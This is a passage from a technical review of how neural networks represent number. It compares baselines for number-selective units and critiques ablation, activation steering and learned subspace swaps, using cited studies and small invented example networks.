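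The closest thing to a reply from Nieder's group is Nasr and Nieder's later study of zero. It used 600 images, 40 per condition, and 10.5% of units still passed, far more than Zhang and Wu found with 20 per condition. However, the numbers ran only from zero to four, and Nasr and Nieder multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by random noise with a standard deviation of 15%. They needed the noise because images of zero dots are all identical, but it also makes small differences between stimulus sets harder to detect. If noise doubles the standard deviation of a unit's responses, detecting the same difference takes four times as many images. Repeating the test with several noise levels and numbers of images would show how many of the units are selective because of the noise.

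Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, asked whether dots were too unlike the photographs used in training. They trained and tested networks on computer-generated images of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts, with 1,000 test images for each number. Only 0.05% of units (19 units) were selective for number in the network trained on number, compared with 0.39% in the network trained on objects, and all 19 responded most strongly to 28 or 30. Yet the number-trained network's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.57, compared with about 0.06 for guessing among 16 numbers. The object-trained network did poorly at number even when Brandes and colleagues fitted a new decoder to each of its layers.

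| Study | Training | Images per condition | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Objects | 7 | 9.6% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 20 | about 2% |
| Zhang and Wu | Objects | 80 | 0% |
| Zhang and Wu | None | 7 | 12.8% |
| Zhang and Wu | Number | 100 | about 60% |
| Nasr and Nieder | Objects | 40, with noise | 10.5% |
| Nasr and Nieder | None | 40, with noise | 16.9% |
| Brandes and colleagues | Objects | 1,000 per number | 0.39% |
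| Brandes and colleagues | Number | 1,000 per number | 0.05% |

The share of selective units differs by a factor of about 1,000 between the two number-trained networks, although both could name numbers. This is partly due to the number of images, but Brandes and colleagues' stimulus sets also differed more from one another, and one contained objects the network had never seen. The share of selective units is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned, and a comparison with a baseline is meaningful only if both networks receive the same images and noise.

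### What training on natural images changes

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (November 2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues looked for an effect of training in the population activity by comparing untrained and trained versions of twelve image networks of different designs. They studied AlexNet, a standard convolutional network, in ten training states, including training on shuffled labels, without labels and on synthetic images.

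The table compares untrained AlexNets with ones trained to recognise objects in photographs. The last two rows give the accuracy of linear decoders that compared two arrays of dots, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Untrained | Trained on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Sharpness of their tuning (selectivity index) | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Which array has more dots? | 84.5% | 85.4% |
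| Which has the larger share of white dots, when the other has more white dots? | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Training hardly affected the ordinary comparison of number. Across eight combinations of dot and background colours, the trained networks' advantage over the untrained ones was between 0.9 and 6.4 percentage points. The last row is a harder test, because the larger number goes with the smaller proportion. For example, an array with 5 white dots out of 10 has more white dots than one with 3 out of 4, but a smaller share of white. On this test, the untrained networks were at chance and the trained ones were somewhat above it.

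To explain the difference, Cho and colleagues examined the directions in which activity changed with number and with the proportion of white dots. They measured the *principal angle*, the smallest angle between the subspaces formed by these two sets of directions. If the closest directions are 30 degrees apart, removing the proportion direction also removes 75% of the variance along the number direction. At 60 degrees, it removes only 25%. Training increased this angle in all twelve designs. It also reduced the overlap between the clouds of responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

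They then edited the activations of trained networks to change one property at a time. A larger angle made it easier to remove one quantity without making the other harder to decode, but had little effect on how well either could be decoded. More overlap made decoding worse. The experiment measured how well the quantities could be decoded and did not test whether the networks use them.

Networks trained on photographs without category labels also developed the separation, as did networks trained on synthetic images, where richer visual structure produced more of it. When networks were trained on the same photographs with the labels randomly shuffled, the two quantities ended up less separate than before training, so an untrained network does not always show the least separation.

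One of the baselines also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. An AlexNet trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5% on the conflict trials, higher than the 60.6% for an AlexNet trained on photographs. But it scored lower when number and proportion agreed (52.3% against 78.9%) and lower overall (56.4% against 75.2%). Cho and colleagues have no explanation for this exception, and conclude that geometry alone does not determine performance.

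On current evidence, image networks can distinguish numbers before any training, and training on images mainly makes number easier to separate from other quantities. Testing for an equivalent effect in the counting network would require control sets of pictures, to see whether training increases the angle between number and features such as area or the spread of the letters.

### How far this carries over to recurrent networks

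An untrained recurrent network has memory, but it may not last long. Suppose the counting network starts from the default random weights of PyTorch, the software Thompson and colleagues used. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, these have a variance of $1/(3\times 2048)$. Of the inputs, 1,024 come from the old state, and the function $f$ shrinks negative values to a tenth. If about half the units are negative, a small difference between two states shrinks at each glimpse by a factor of about

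$$\sqrt{\frac{1024}{3\times 2048}\times\frac{1+0.1^2}{2}}\approx 0.29$$

After three glimpses, only about 2% of the difference remains, so the untrained network would respond mostly to the last glimpse or two and could not keep a running count.

The untrained counting network could still have tuning curves that vary with number. Because $f$ is nonlinear, a unit's average activity over the twelve glimpses depends on how widely the glimpses scatter, so the average combines information that the network no longer holds. Each glimpse also contains a compressed view of its surroundings. We therefore expect graded tuning curves and perhaps an ordered number line. Ramping over all twelve glimpses is less likely, since average activity should level off after the first few. If this prediction is right, ramping is better evidence of training than the other three signatures, though any task that requires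 memory might produce it.

For dimensionality, there is direct evidence from random recurrent networks. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, a study from May 2026, analysed networks that follow the rule

$$h_i(t)+\frac{dh_i}{dt}=\sum_j J_{ij}\,r_j(t)+f_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the summed input to unit $i$, $r_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $f_i$ is a constant external input that stands for the animal's current situation, or *context*. The connections $J_{ij}$ are random, with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. If $g$ is above 1 and the input is weak, the activity fluctuates chaotically and never settles.

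Zhao and colleagues calculated the participation ratio of these fluctuations for recordings of limited length. The result was consistent with recordings from primate motor cortex, although the model has no structure designed for movement. Low dimensionality therefore does not necessarily mean that a network's wiring is specially organised.

The agreement is not strong evidence that the cortex is random either. Cortical activity typically stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so one movement provides only about ten independent samples. This limits the estimate to about ten dimensions, whatever the wiring. The random network matched the data better than a model of independent neurons, but Zhao and colleagues warn that at current recording lengths, dimensionality is insensitive to many properties of the network. They therefore calculated what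 a random network predicts for four other measurements.

| Measurement | Prediction for a random network |
|---|---|
| Dimensionality of the fluctuations as the input gets stronger | Does not change in one direction only |
| Similarity of average activity in two contexts | Depends weakly on input strength and levels off |
| Similarity in the orientation of the fluctuations in two contexts | Changes much faster with input strength |
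| Dimensionality of average activity across many contexts | Grows predictably with the number of contexts |

They consider the second a weak test and think the third may be more sensitive to network structure than dimensionality is. The fourth is the closest to the analysis of the counting network, if each picture counts as a context. The theory's exact predictions don't transfer, because it assumes constant inputs that are independent across units, while the counting network receives a new glimpse at every step. But simulating the untrained counting network on the same pictures would give the right comparison without any theory.

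### Baselines for a counting network

The first baseline is the same architecture before training. Saving each run's initial weights lets the researcher compare every trained network with its own starting point. The researcher should also try several scales of initial weights, because the strength of random connections affects how long activity lasts and whether it becomes chaotic. A sign that appears at only one scale is not a general property of the architecture.

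Training the same network on another task shows whether a sign depends on learning number. Naming the letter would be a poor choice of task, because a single glimpse can be enough and the network would have little need for a memory. Judging whether most of the letters are in the left or right half of the picture would be better, because it requires combining glimpses. Training on the map of letter locations without the loss for number would test whether the signs of number come from storing the locations.

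Shuffling the labels keeps the pictures and the training procedure but removes the relation between each picture and its answer. In the counting network, the researcher would have to shuffle the maps as well, because a correct map reveals the number. The researcher should also report whether the network memorised the shuffled answers. If it didn't, it may have learned little more than to give every number the same probability, and its activity would be weak evidence about the effects of successful training.

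In their preprint, Thompson and colleagues report none of these three baselines for their coding analyses, which they ran only on the trained dual-stream network. They acknowledge that others have found number detectors in untrained networks and in networks trained on objects. They argue that such detectors can't explain how a network learns to count unfamiliar things, since standard networks trained to name exact numbers generalise poorly. That argument supports their account of the network's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the four signatures result from learning to count.

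Thompson and colleagues' published article compares its ablated and control networks with the full network by accuracy. These networks could also be checked for the four signatures. The recurrent network that received the whole picture twelve times would be especially useful to check, because it was trained on number but generalised poorly. If its recurrent layer showed the same signatures, they could not explain why the full network succeeds.

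## Does the network use the units and directions that these methods find?

Thompson and colleagues' ablations removed whole input streams, so they did not test whether the network uses the tuned units or the direction of the number line. To test that, a researcher has to change the activity inside the trained network and see how its answer changes. The public recordings are not enough, because the rest of the network has to run again on the changed activity.

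### A unit that tracks number but does nothing

A signal can be easy to read and still have no effect. In this small invented network, $x_t$ is 1 when the gaze reaches a new item and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is the distance the gaze has just moved:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+x_t,\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}+x_t+g_t,\qquad C_t=C_{t-1}+g_t$$

All three units start at 0, and the network's answer is $B-C$. The table shows four pictures. *Silencing* a unit here means holding it at 0.

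| Picture | A | B | C | Answer | Answer with A silenced | Answer with C silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items, gaze moves 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 items, gaze moves 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 items, gaze moves 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 items, gaze moves 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

Unit A's activity equals the number in every picture, but its only outgoing connection is to itself, so silencing it doesn't change the network's answers. Unit C's mean response is 5 for both numbers, so its tuning curve is flat and an analysis of variance would discard it. But silencing it makes every answer wrong.

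Decoding does not show which units the network uses. Among the linear decoders that recover the number exactly, the one with the smallest weights has weights of 2/3 on A, 1/3 on B and −1/3 on C, so its largest weight is on A, the only unit that the network does not use.

Idle units like A are plausible in real networks. Some units respond to number before any training, and a unit with no influence on the answer does not affect the loss, so training can leave it in place.

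### Silencing chosen units

A silencing test of the counting network's tuned units could go like this:

1. Choose the units on one half of the pictures, for example those that prefer 4.
2. Hold them at a fixed value at every glimpse while the network processes the other half.
3. Record the accuracy for each number and the direction of the errors.
4. Repeat the test with many random sets of units, matched to the chosen set in size, average activity and strength of outgoing weights.

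If the network uses these units to recognise fours, silencing them should harm its answers to pictures of four more than its answers to pictures of one. It should also harm its answers to pictures of four more than silencing nearly all the random sets does. The rule for choosing the units affects this test too. Wu and colleagues found no peaked units when they used a linear ranking in their audit of language models, so silencing the top units from such a ranking would never test a peaked one.

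The result depends on the value a unit is held at. Holding unit C at 0 produces errors of 3 or 7, but holding it at its mean of 5 produces errors of 2. In a recurrent network, silencing units at every glimpse also changes all the later states, so silencing them only at the last glimpse is a narrower test of whether the readout uses them.

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. If a later stage takes the maximum of two units with identical activity, silencing either one changes nothing, but silencing both removes the signal.

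Researchers have argued over such results in image classifiers. For networks trained on handwritten digits, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports a rank correlation of only 0.095 between a unit's selectivity for one class of image and the harm caused by silencing it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues in response that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Silencing a single unit often severely reduced accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted this loss reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites another experiment in which silencing many units together suggested that selectivity helps, and warns that redundancy can make tests of single units misleading.

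Silencing also shows little about learning because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, it removes a unit from a network that trained with that unit present. To test whether a network needs selective units at all, researchers have instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity.

Pohl and colleagues cite a parallel experiment in monkeys, in which a drug that inactivated number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex stopped the animals' behavioural responses to number. This is evidence that the region matters for those responses, but such a drug also reaches neighbouring neurons with other tuning, so the result does not show that the number-sensitive neurons in particular are responsible.

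### Number units that existed before training

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) silenced units to test whether number units that exist before training matter afterwards. Their image network had four layers with some recurrent connections. After training on object recognition, it learned to name the number of dots, from 1 to 9, in pictures that balanced dot size, total area and spread. Its accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, to 99.6%.

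Most of the early number units did not keep their tuning. In the last layer, which the researchers compare with the parietal cortex, 6% of units were selective for number before number training under the two-way analysis of variance. After training, 2.9% of those units had the same preferred number, 17% had a different one, and 80% were no longer selective.

When Mistry and colleagues then cut the connections from the persistent units to the output, accuracy stayed at 99.7%. When they instead cut the connections from all the other units, accuracy fell to 25%. They conclude that number units from before training are not essential to the trained network's sense of number.

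These figures make the test look stronger than it is. The persistent units made up about 0.2% of the layer, or roughly 50 of 25,000, and removing any 50 units might have had no visible effect. Mistry and colleagues describe no comparison with random sets of the same size. They also report no loss after removing units that persist under a looser definition, which includes units that respond to features such as area as well as number. About 13% of the layer's units met this definition, so the result is more informative, but it still needs a random control.

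The experiment left out the units that switched to another number, which were far more common than those that kept theirs. It also could not show whether the early units helped the network learn. To test that, researchers would have to remove the early units before number training and check whether the network learns more slowly than networks that have lost random units.

Mistry and colleagues also found an arch in the MDS plot after training. They interpret its second axis as a code for distance from the middle number, 5. Any arch has an axis like this, so the plot alone doesn't show that the network uses such a code. Shifting the network's activity along that axis would show whether doing so changes the answer.

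### Moving activity along a direction

To test a number line, a researcher can take the mean responses $\mu_2$ and $\mu_4$ to two and four items and add a multiple of their difference to the state for a single picture:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\mu_4-\mu_2)$$

For a picture of two items, the network's answer should become 3 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 4 at $\alpha=1$. Random vectors of the same length should change the answer less, and so should vectors along which activity changes with area or spread but not with number.

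In the invented network, the means are (2, 7, 5) and (4, 9, 5), so the difference is (2, 2, 0). Adding this difference to the activity for any picture of two gives the answer 4, as predicted. But half of the shift's squared length lies along the idle unit A. The result shows that the network uses some part of this direction, and only separate shifts along A and B would show which part.

A shift can also work by activating a normally silent unit. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small example with three hidden units, each silent below a threshold. The network assigns a state to class A if the units' activations add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The table gives the activations before and after adding the difference between the class means to the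 B states. Its last row gives the activations for the average of the two A states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

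The test seems to succeed for both shifted states because they change to class A, but the first changes only through unit 3, which is silent for every natural state. One suggestion is to move a shifted state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Doing this to the first state silences unit 3, and the state no longer counts as A.

But in the last row, that remedy also cancels the second shift, which had worked through an ordinary unit. This happens because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, which the network does not assign to A either. A state halfway between two real ones may be as unlike the states the network normally produces as one outside their range.

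The counting network's means are averages over letters in many different places, so a shift from one mean to another might not match any picture. Unlike most networks, this one has a map layer where this can be checked. If the shift marks four extra cells at a quarter of full strength, a linear readout could count them as one more letter, and the answer would rise as predicted even though the map showed no new letter.

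### Swapping the count between two runs

A researcher can also copy part of the state from one run of the network into another, instead of constructing a shift from averages. Grant and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of number variables, using *distributed alignment search*, a method that compares the network with a simple program that has named variables.

Their tasks presented a sequence of 1 to 20 item symbols followed by a trigger symbol. The network then had to produce the same number of response symbols, followed by an end symbol. Training left out the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17. The multi-object task had three item symbols and a separate response symbol, the single-object task had one of each, and the same-object task used one symbol for both.

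The researchers trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs). GRUs are also gated, but they are simpler than LSTMs and have a single state. The researchers analysed only networks that exceeded 99% accuracy. For the recurrent networks, they considered two programs. The *up-down* program keeps a variable for the current phase and a single count that rises with every item and falls with every response. The *up-up* program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

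Each swap combines the state of a target run with that of a source run:

$$\hat h=Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ rotates the state into new coordinates, and $D$ selects the ones that should hold the variable. The target run then continues from $\hat h$. Suppose the source run has received one item, and the target run has received two and has two more to come. The target run would normally produce four responses, but it should produce three if the swap transfers the count.

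The researchers learned $Q$ from 10,000 swaps, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting $Q$ until the network produced the responses the program predicted. They then tested new swaps and counted one as correct only if the network got every remaining predictable symbol right.

| Network and map $Q$ | Variable swapped | Multi-object | Single-object | Same-object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | Up-down count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
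| GRU, rotation | Up-up item count | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| LSTM, rotation | Up-down count | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, rotation | Up-up item count | 54.2% | 40.9% | 86.0% |
| GRU, flexible linear map | Up-down count | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GRU, flexible linear map | Up-up item count | 91.7% | 98.4% | 97.4% |

In the multi-object task, the swap results strongly support the idea that the networks keep a single count that rises and then falls. The networks learned this count even though no symbol stood for any particular number.

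In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the errors formed no consistent pattern. Swapping a single learned direction in an LSTM of the same size gave the predicted behaviour 82.6% of the time. The two units may still contribute to the count, but other units must represent much of it.

### Where the symbolic description broke down

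The count was less discrete than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues compare this with the errors people make with numbers, but the training data may partly explain it. Every sequence with 20 items passes through the smaller counts first, so both the network and the rotation were trained on more examples of small numbers.

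Neither program fitted the GRUs in the same-object task under a rotation. In a plot of one of these networks, the state moves along a line as items arrive. At the trigger, it jumps to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction again, at a rate that depends on the number of items. The researchers wrote a third program to match this behaviour, but its swaps reached only 58.1%.

They then allowed $Q$ to be a more flexible linear map, in which the directions for different variables need not be at right angles. This raised accuracy for the same-object GRUs to 99.1% for the up-down count and 97.4% for the up-up item count. Since one count is the difference between the other two, a flexible map can convert between the programs. High accuracy with such a map therefore shows that a researcher can control the count, but not which program describes the network best. The third program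 still reached only 72.2% in the multi-object task and 89.4% in the same-object task, so the map did not make every program fit.

The transformers kept no running count. Replacing the whole state after the first layer at one position did not change their behaviour in 96.4% of multi-object tests. A recurrent network would have continued from the new state. The transformers attend to all the earlier symbols and recompute the answer at every step. Grant and colleagues prove that passing a running count from symbol to symbol would require a new attention layer for each step, and these transformers had only two layers.

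The contribution of a single symbol, +1 for an item and −1 for a response, did transfer. These swaps worked 80.0% of the time. The transformers could partly rely on a symbol's position in the sequence, and when the researchers inserted meaningless symbols to make position less informative, the success rate rose to 93.5%.

Thompson and colleagues' network is a harder case because it may store only the letters' locations, without a separate count. The number readout receives input only from the map layer, so a swap could not change the answer without changing activity in that layer. The programs to compare would be one that stores a number and one that stores a set of occupied cells.

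### Swaps that work by the wrong route

A learned swap can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the direction it replaces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when the direction combines a signal that has no effect with a normally dormant unit.

We can see this in the invented network by adding a unit D that stays at 0 for all real pictures and letting the answer be $B-C+2D$. We then swap activity from a picture of four into a picture of two.

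| What the swap replaces | Change in A | Change in D | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction $(A+D)/\sqrt2$ | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The direction $(A-D)/\sqrt2$ | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both units completely | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the direction $(A+D)/\sqrt2$ changes the answer from 2 to 4, as it would if the network used that direction to represent the count. But A has no effect on the answer, and D normally carries no information. Swapping both units completely shows that the network doesn't use the direction this way. The answer stays at 2, because D has the same value in both pictures.

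Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model. It seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, but earlier work had found that its layer contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in another part of the model, and that one passed further checks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute how common the problem is in practice. The paper adds pathways to real models that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts. Because these pathways are known in advance, the paper can identify which interventions work by the wrong route and score methods for detecting them.

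In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz compare learned swaps in language models with copying the whole state, which involves no learning. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, as +2 and −2 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

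Changing a learned direction often moved the answer further than replacing the entire input did. In one model that completed a film review, changing a single direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far. The usual objective for training the direction rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the full replacement, most of the excess disappeared.

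The swaps in counting networks used the same kind of objective, and their score can't exceed 100%, so an effect that is too large could go unnoticed. One check would be to take two runs in the same phase with different counts and copy the whole state from one to the other, then copy only its components along the count directions. The two copies should change the network's preference for stopping by similar amounts.

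Testing on new numbers doesn't remove this doubt. *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count* (Grant, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of GRUs with 20 units, tested its swaps on numbers that weren't used to fit the rotation. This guards against memorised swaps, but not against the false direction in the table, which works for every number. The method's failure with the up-up program and in the same-object GRUs is better evidence that it doesn't succeed automatically.

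Swapping part of one state that the network visits for part of another can also create a state that it never visits. Suppose the visited states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. In a study of divergent representations, Grant and colleagues found that learned swaps and mean-difference shifts both moved language models' activity away from its natural distribution.

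Training the swap to produce activity near the average of natural states with the intended values reduced the problem. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance between swapped and natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### Storage by size instead of direction

Linear swaps can also miss a signal that the network depends on. Suppose a single unit stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 as 3 + 0.5 + 0.02, or 3.52. A later stage reads them by taking the largest part, subtracting it, and continuing with the remainder. Adding 0.2 changes the second digit from 5 to 7, but no direction holds that digit alone, because all three digits share the same direction.

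In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this kind of storage in small GRUs. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more units reached 100%.

A GRU updates its state with

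$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the proposed new activity, $z_t$ is a set of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. With 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different times, which left each position in the sequence with its own units.

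The researchers first tried swapping a separate subspace for each position, and then one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tested storage by size. To replace the symbol at position $j$, they added the difference between learned vectors for the new and old symbols, at a scale that depended on the position:

$$h'=h+s_j\odot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}),\qquad s_j=g\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b$$

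The table shows how often each intervention produced the predicted sequence.

| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change of size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, a search limited to linear subspaces would have found almost nothing, although the networks could do the task. With 64 units, linear and nonlinear decoders also failed to recover the whole sequence at once, but a decoder that removed each symbol before reading the next recovered it almost perfectly. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removed the exponential change of scale, reduced the intervention's accuracy in these networks from 87% to 21%.

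Changing the size also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because these networks' gates also close in order, so changing the size can imitate the real pattern. A successful intervention can therefore be consistent with more than one account of how a network stores information.

They found storage by size only in small GRUs trained to recall symbols in order, and they don't know whether it occurs in more complex tasks. With 1,024 recurrent units and at most five letters, the counting network may well have enough room for linear storage, so linear swaps are a reasonable first test. If the swaps failed, retraining the network at several sizes would help show whether the count was missing or stored in another form.
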